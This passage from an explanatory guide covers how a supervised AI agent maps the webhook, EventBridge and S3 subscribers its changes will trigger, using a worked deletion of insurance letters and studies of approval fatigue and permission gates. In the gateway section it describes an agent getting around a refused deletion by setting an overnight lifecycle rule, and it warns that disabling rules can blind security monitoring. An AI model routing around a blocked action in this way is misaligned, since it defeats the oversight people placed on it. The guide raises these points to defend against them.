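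Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much it helps to show people earlier events before they approve an agent's action. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions, half of which broke a restriction set by the user. Volunteers approved 55% of the forbidden actions when they saw a conventional prompt, 32.5% when they saw a full log of earlier events, and 24.2% when they saw the same facts arranged around the action's consequence. The difference between the last two could be chance, so the facts seem to matter more than their layout.

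### Why an unseen level isn't zero

At the retailer, the repository's own list contained only two of the seven or more systems that the merge into `price-list` would reach. If the agent had entered zero for the organization, the supervisor would have had no reason to ask the organization's owner about the rest.

A zero also distorts any calculation of whether asking is worthwhile. Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Software World Models*, give a cost rule for coding agents whose changes might break other components. Let *p* be the probability that a component breaks. Checking it first pays if:

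cost of check + *p* × cost of precaution < the smaller of (cost of precaution) and (*p* × cost of damage)

The left side is the cost of checking, then taking the precaution only if it is needed. The right side is the cost of skipping the check and either taking the precaution anyway or accepting the risk, whichever costs less.

Suppose a question to an owner costs $20 of people's time, a precaution costs $200 and the damage would cost $2,000. Asking is worthwhile when *p* is between about 1% and 90%. Nobody can estimate *p* precisely for a level they can't see, but the range is wide enough that a rough guess will do. If the agent sets *p* to zero, the right side becomes zero and asking never seems worthwhile, so the agent skips the question that would have corrected its estimate.

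Counting an unseen level as dangerous would also be wrong. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown", and in their tests a gate blocked both violations and unknowns. Under this gate, agents finished 83% to 88% of legitimate tasks when the record of events was complete, and 77% when part of it was missing. The researchers suggest sending unknown cases to a person, along with a statement of what evidence is missing.

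### Severity and missing levels

The decision depends mainly on how bad the worst plausible reaction is and how much of the list is missing.

A webhook could in theory start any process, so the supervisor needs to limit which effects count as plausible. They can consider what people at the company have connected to similar resources and what a subscriber could do with the data. For example, a push to a repository that holds production code could plausibly cause a deployment, but deleting a photo from a newsletter folder is unlikely to trigger a payment.

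Adding up the expected harm across all subscribers can hide the most harmful one. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) scores a proposed repair by multiplying each nearby service's share of traffic by the probability that the repair will degrade it, and adding the results. This makes sense for outages. But a function that closes claims may run only a few times a day, so it would add little to the score even though it could do the most harm.

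Missing levels are a better measure of the gap than missing entries. If a request for an organization's webhooks is refused, the agent could miss 20 subscribers to a push, whereas an unlisted reader of a log probably matters little. If the company has two independent lists, their overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many subscribers are missing.

| Worst plausible reaction | All relevant levels read | A relevant level missing |
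|---|---|---|
| Harmless or easy to repeat, such as a log entry or test build | Proceed | Proceed and keep the report |
| Reversible with effort, such as a deployment | Try one item, then spread out the rest | Ask the administrator to complete the list |
| Hard to take back, such as a payment or a message to customers | Ask the subscriber's owner, then try one item | Stop until someone fills the gap |

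Trying one item first limits the damage to one reaction per event at each subscriber. The records manager would get one email instead of 40,000. But the item has to be typical of the rest, and a single item may not trigger reactions that depend on a threshold, like the ServiceNow workflow that lowered a user's clearance only after a fourth asset.

Spreading the change over hours or days gives people time to notice a problem and stop the agent, and it avoids overloading the receiving servers. It doesn't help if the first event does all the harm, as when a single push deploys broken code.

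Asking the resource's administrator is often the easiest option, because they may need only a few minutes to make the missing calls. On platforms such as Shopify, no administrator can list other apps' subscriptions, so the supervisor has to ask the apps' vendors.

Stopping also has drawbacks. If the agent is removing a leaked password from a repository, each hour of delay gives an intruder more time to use it. In that case the supervisor may reasonably let the agent proceed without knowing everything the change will trigger.

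### Switching subscribers off during the change

Disabling the subscribers while making the change prevents them from reacting, but they also miss the events.

On GitHub, the administrator should deactivate the webhook instead of deleting it, because nobody can restore a deleted one, according to GitHub's *Disabling webhooks*. GitHub can resend only deliveries from the past three days, according to *Redelivering webhooks*. An event that occurs while the webhook is inactive has no delivery to resend, so the subscriber has probably missed it for good.

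It would be safer for the subscriber's owner to stop the receiving server and leave the webhook on. GitHub would then record each delivery as failed. GitHub doesn't resend failed deliveries automatically, but its *About webhook delivery failures* describes how a script can find and resend them. The owner would have three days to choose which ones to resend.

AWS's *DisableRule* warns that an EventBridge rule may keep matching events for a short time after the call that disables it. An agent that starts deleting immediately after disabling a rule could still trigger it. The call also doesn't work on rules that an AWS service manages.

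EventBridge can resend missed events only if someone has created an archive that covers them. An archive stores events from one bus, including those that match no rule, as an answer in *events not matching any rules* confirms. According to AWS's *Archiving and replaying events in Amazon EventBridge*, the owner can replay events from a chosen period to chosen rules, so the other subscribers don't receive them twice. AWS recommends waiting ten minutes before a replay so late events can reach the archive, and doesn't guarantee that events will be replayed in their original order. Replayed events contain a `replay-name` field, which a program can use to treat them differently.

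Replaying an event also causes the reaction that the supervisor wanted to avoid. If the insurer disabled the claims rule, deleted the letters and replayed the events, the function would close the same claims a day later. A replay is useful only if the owner has changed the function in the meantime or if the aim was only to delay the reaction.

Unless someone replays the missed events, copies of the data, such as the insurer's search index, become outdated. The disabled subscriber also misses events from everyone else's changes.

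Some subscribers are part of a company's defences. *AWS EventBridge Rule Disabled or Deleted*, from the security-monitoring vendor Elastic, describes an alert for successful calls that disable or delete a rule, which intruders may make to hide what they do next. An agent that disables rules can therefore cause the security team to miss events, and can also look like an attacker. Elastic advises companies to let only a few administrative roles disable or delete rules.

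S3's direct notifications are the worst candidates for this method because an entry can't be disabled, only removed. The agent would have to rewrite the bucket's whole notification configuration to remove the entry, then again to restore it. If the agent crashed in between, the subscriber would stay disconnected.

An agent should therefore not disable someone else's subscriber on its own initiative, even if its credential allows it. The owner can disable it and agree on a time to switch it back on. The best subscribers to disable are those that send notifications to people, because a missed email doesn't leave a database out of date.

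### Reading the list again and checking the deliveries

If a supervisor approves a change on Friday and the agent makes it on Monday, another team may have added a webhook in between. The agent should read every list again just before the change and compare it with the one in the report. If a relevant subscriber has appeared, or a level that was visible has become unreadable, the approval should lapse. Hossain and colleagues apply the same principle to the action itself, repeating the check if the action's details change after the review.

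Even a fresh list can differ from the subscribers S3 is currently notifying, because AWS usually takes about five minutes to apply a change to a notification configuration. The agent should therefore count a subscriber as active if it appears in either the old list or the new one.

A small gap will always exist between the agent's last reading of the subscription lists and the change, because these platforms offer no way to lock the subscriptions. During a long job, the agent can read the lists again between batches.

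Afterwards, the agent compares the deliveries with its forecast. On GitHub, the delivery log gives the time, event type and status code of each delivery, and the agent can request only the failures. On EventBridge, the `MatchedEvents` metric counts the events that matched a rule, and `FailedInvocations` counts deliveries that failed permanently.

If a rule matched many more events than the agent caused, someone else may be changing the same bucket, or the pattern may cover an event type the agent overlooked. Any rule that ran during the change but wasn't in the forecast should be checked immediately. A small shortfall is less worrying, because the metrics can be incomplete and, according to AWS, some of its services send events to EventBridge only on a best-effort basis. AWS also says that EventBridge retries deliveries for up to 24 hours, so the agent should repeat the comparison the next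 day.

### Too slow for routine edits

A coding agent may push dozens of times a day, and a report for each push would be more trouble than most of the mistakes it prevented. Under the cost rule from Su and colleagues, a $20 check is never worthwhile if the damage would cost only $100 and the precaution $200.

The full procedure should apply only above a threshold. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks an action, allows it or sends it to a person, depending on whether someone can undo the action and how much damage it could do. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* bases the threshold on the system's confidence that it can roll the action back. A company might allow all pushes to branches that nobody deploys from, as long as the agent has read the repository's webhooks within the past day.

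The company should set the threshold by which events a change causes and whether it touches the subscriptions. The size of the edit is a bad basis, since the CDK change that removed a queue's subscription was one line long.

### A tidy list can mislead

A supervisor who sees a neat table of six named subscribers may forget that it leaves out systems that poll the resource, and so may be less careful than they would have been without the table.

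This objection is partly right. Hossain and colleagues warn that people may trust a confident summary even when it is wrong, and they haven't yet tested whether reviewers catch false summaries. Their consequence summary also didn't help with forbidden actions that depended on several chained steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 whether they saw the summary or the log. Effects that pass from a subscriber to an onward recipient are chains like this.

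The agent can reduce the risk by putting the missing levels above the list of subscribers and linking each entry to the call that returned it. It should also write "six found, three places not visible" rather than a single total such as "6 subscribers", which is easier to misread.

### People approve without reading

Strong evidence supports this objection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

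Anthropic was making the case for its own product. The testers also weren't risking their own work, so engineers may be more careful with their company's systems. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust.

Rules that people write in advance don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had some participants choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still got prompts for most decisions. In that group, 148 actions that went beyond the user's request still ran, and participants had approved 133 of them.

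Asking the supervisor less often may help. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual prompts. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to disagree with. Either way, one report for the whole deletion uses a supervisor's attention better than 40 prompts for 40 bulk calls. The report should also state whether anyone can undo the change, which *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends for permission prompts in general.

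The stronger reply is to enforce the rule outside the agent. A gateway between the agent and the platform can refuse a deletion unless a recent report exists and, where the rule requires approval, a person has approved the deletion. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, such a gate cut runs with an unauthorized effect from 52 of 120 to 6 of 120 for one agent, and from 58 to 7 for the other.

The gateway has to check the resource as well as the tool. Yan's proxy classifies each tool by its description, so it would treat deleting one letter the same as deleting 40,000. A better gateway would make the listing calls itself, with its own credential. Claude Code already does something similar for code by checking the repository's current state before a command that could discard unsaved work.

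A gateway controls only the calls that pass through it, and an agent whose call is refused may try another way to get the same result. If the gateway blocks bulk deletion, the agent could set a lifecycle rule that deletes the same letters overnight. The company should therefore block every operation that could delete the letters, and remove those permissions from the agent's own role so that it can't bypass the gateway.

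### Deciding on the 40,000 letters

The insurer's report falls in the bottom right of the decision table. The claims and billing functions could both do things that are hard to undo, and three parts of the list are missing. So the agent stops, and the supervisor works through the gaps.

1. The supervisor asks the owners of the two functions what they do. The billing function only lowers an internal storage charge. The claims function closes an open claim when any of its letters disappears, then emails the customer. It ignores letters from claims that are already closed. The claims team finds that 1,800 of the letters belong to 600 open claims, so the deletion would have closed all 600 and sent 600 emails.

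2. The person who requested the deletion had assumed that all the claims were closed, and removes the 1,800 letters from the job. This is better than disabling the claims rule, which would have left 600 open claims without their letters. The job now covers 38,200 letters.

3. The audit queue's owner names two programs that read it, both of which only write reports. A search of the company's code for `claims-archive` finds a script that counts the letters once a month, and its owner doesn't mind a lower count. Neither function starts anything else for closed claims. Other pollers may exist, but their worst plausible reaction now looks like an error in a report.

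4. The records manager unsubscribes from the topic for the day and will get one list of deleted letters instead. This is the only subscriber that anyone switches off, and the records manager will have to confirm the subscription again afterwards.

5. Since the bucket keeps no old versions, the agent copies the letters to a new bucket with no notifications. Restoring a letter would cause a creation event in `claims-archive`, so even an undo would need its own check of subscribers. If the law required the insurer to destroy the letters immediately, it couldn't keep this copy and would need more certainty before starting.

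6. The next morning, the agent reads all the lists again. The bus has a thirteenth rule, but its pattern matches only uploads. Five subscribers remain, so the new forecast is 38,200 × 5 = 191,000 deliveries.

7. The agent deletes one letter from a closed claim and expects five deliveries. The search index drops the letter, the claim stays closed and no customer gets an email. The owners confirm that their systems behaved as expected.

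8. The agent deletes the other 38,199 letters in batches. The job takes 39 requests of up to 1,000 objects each. At one every ten minutes, the last goes out 6 hours and 20 minutes after the first. The agent reads the lists again before each batch and stops if a claim changes status or a rule matches far more events than there were deletions. It also checks the result for each object, because some deletions in a batch can fail while others succeed, according to AWS's *DeleteObjects*.

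9. A day later, the agent compares the final counts with the forecast, and the search team looks for letters that are still in the index. The insurer keeps the copy for 35 days, long enough for any monthly program to run at least once and for its owner to complain.

If the owner of the claims function hadn't replied, the agent should have left the letters alone. Storing them for another week would do far less harm than wrongly closing 600 claims.
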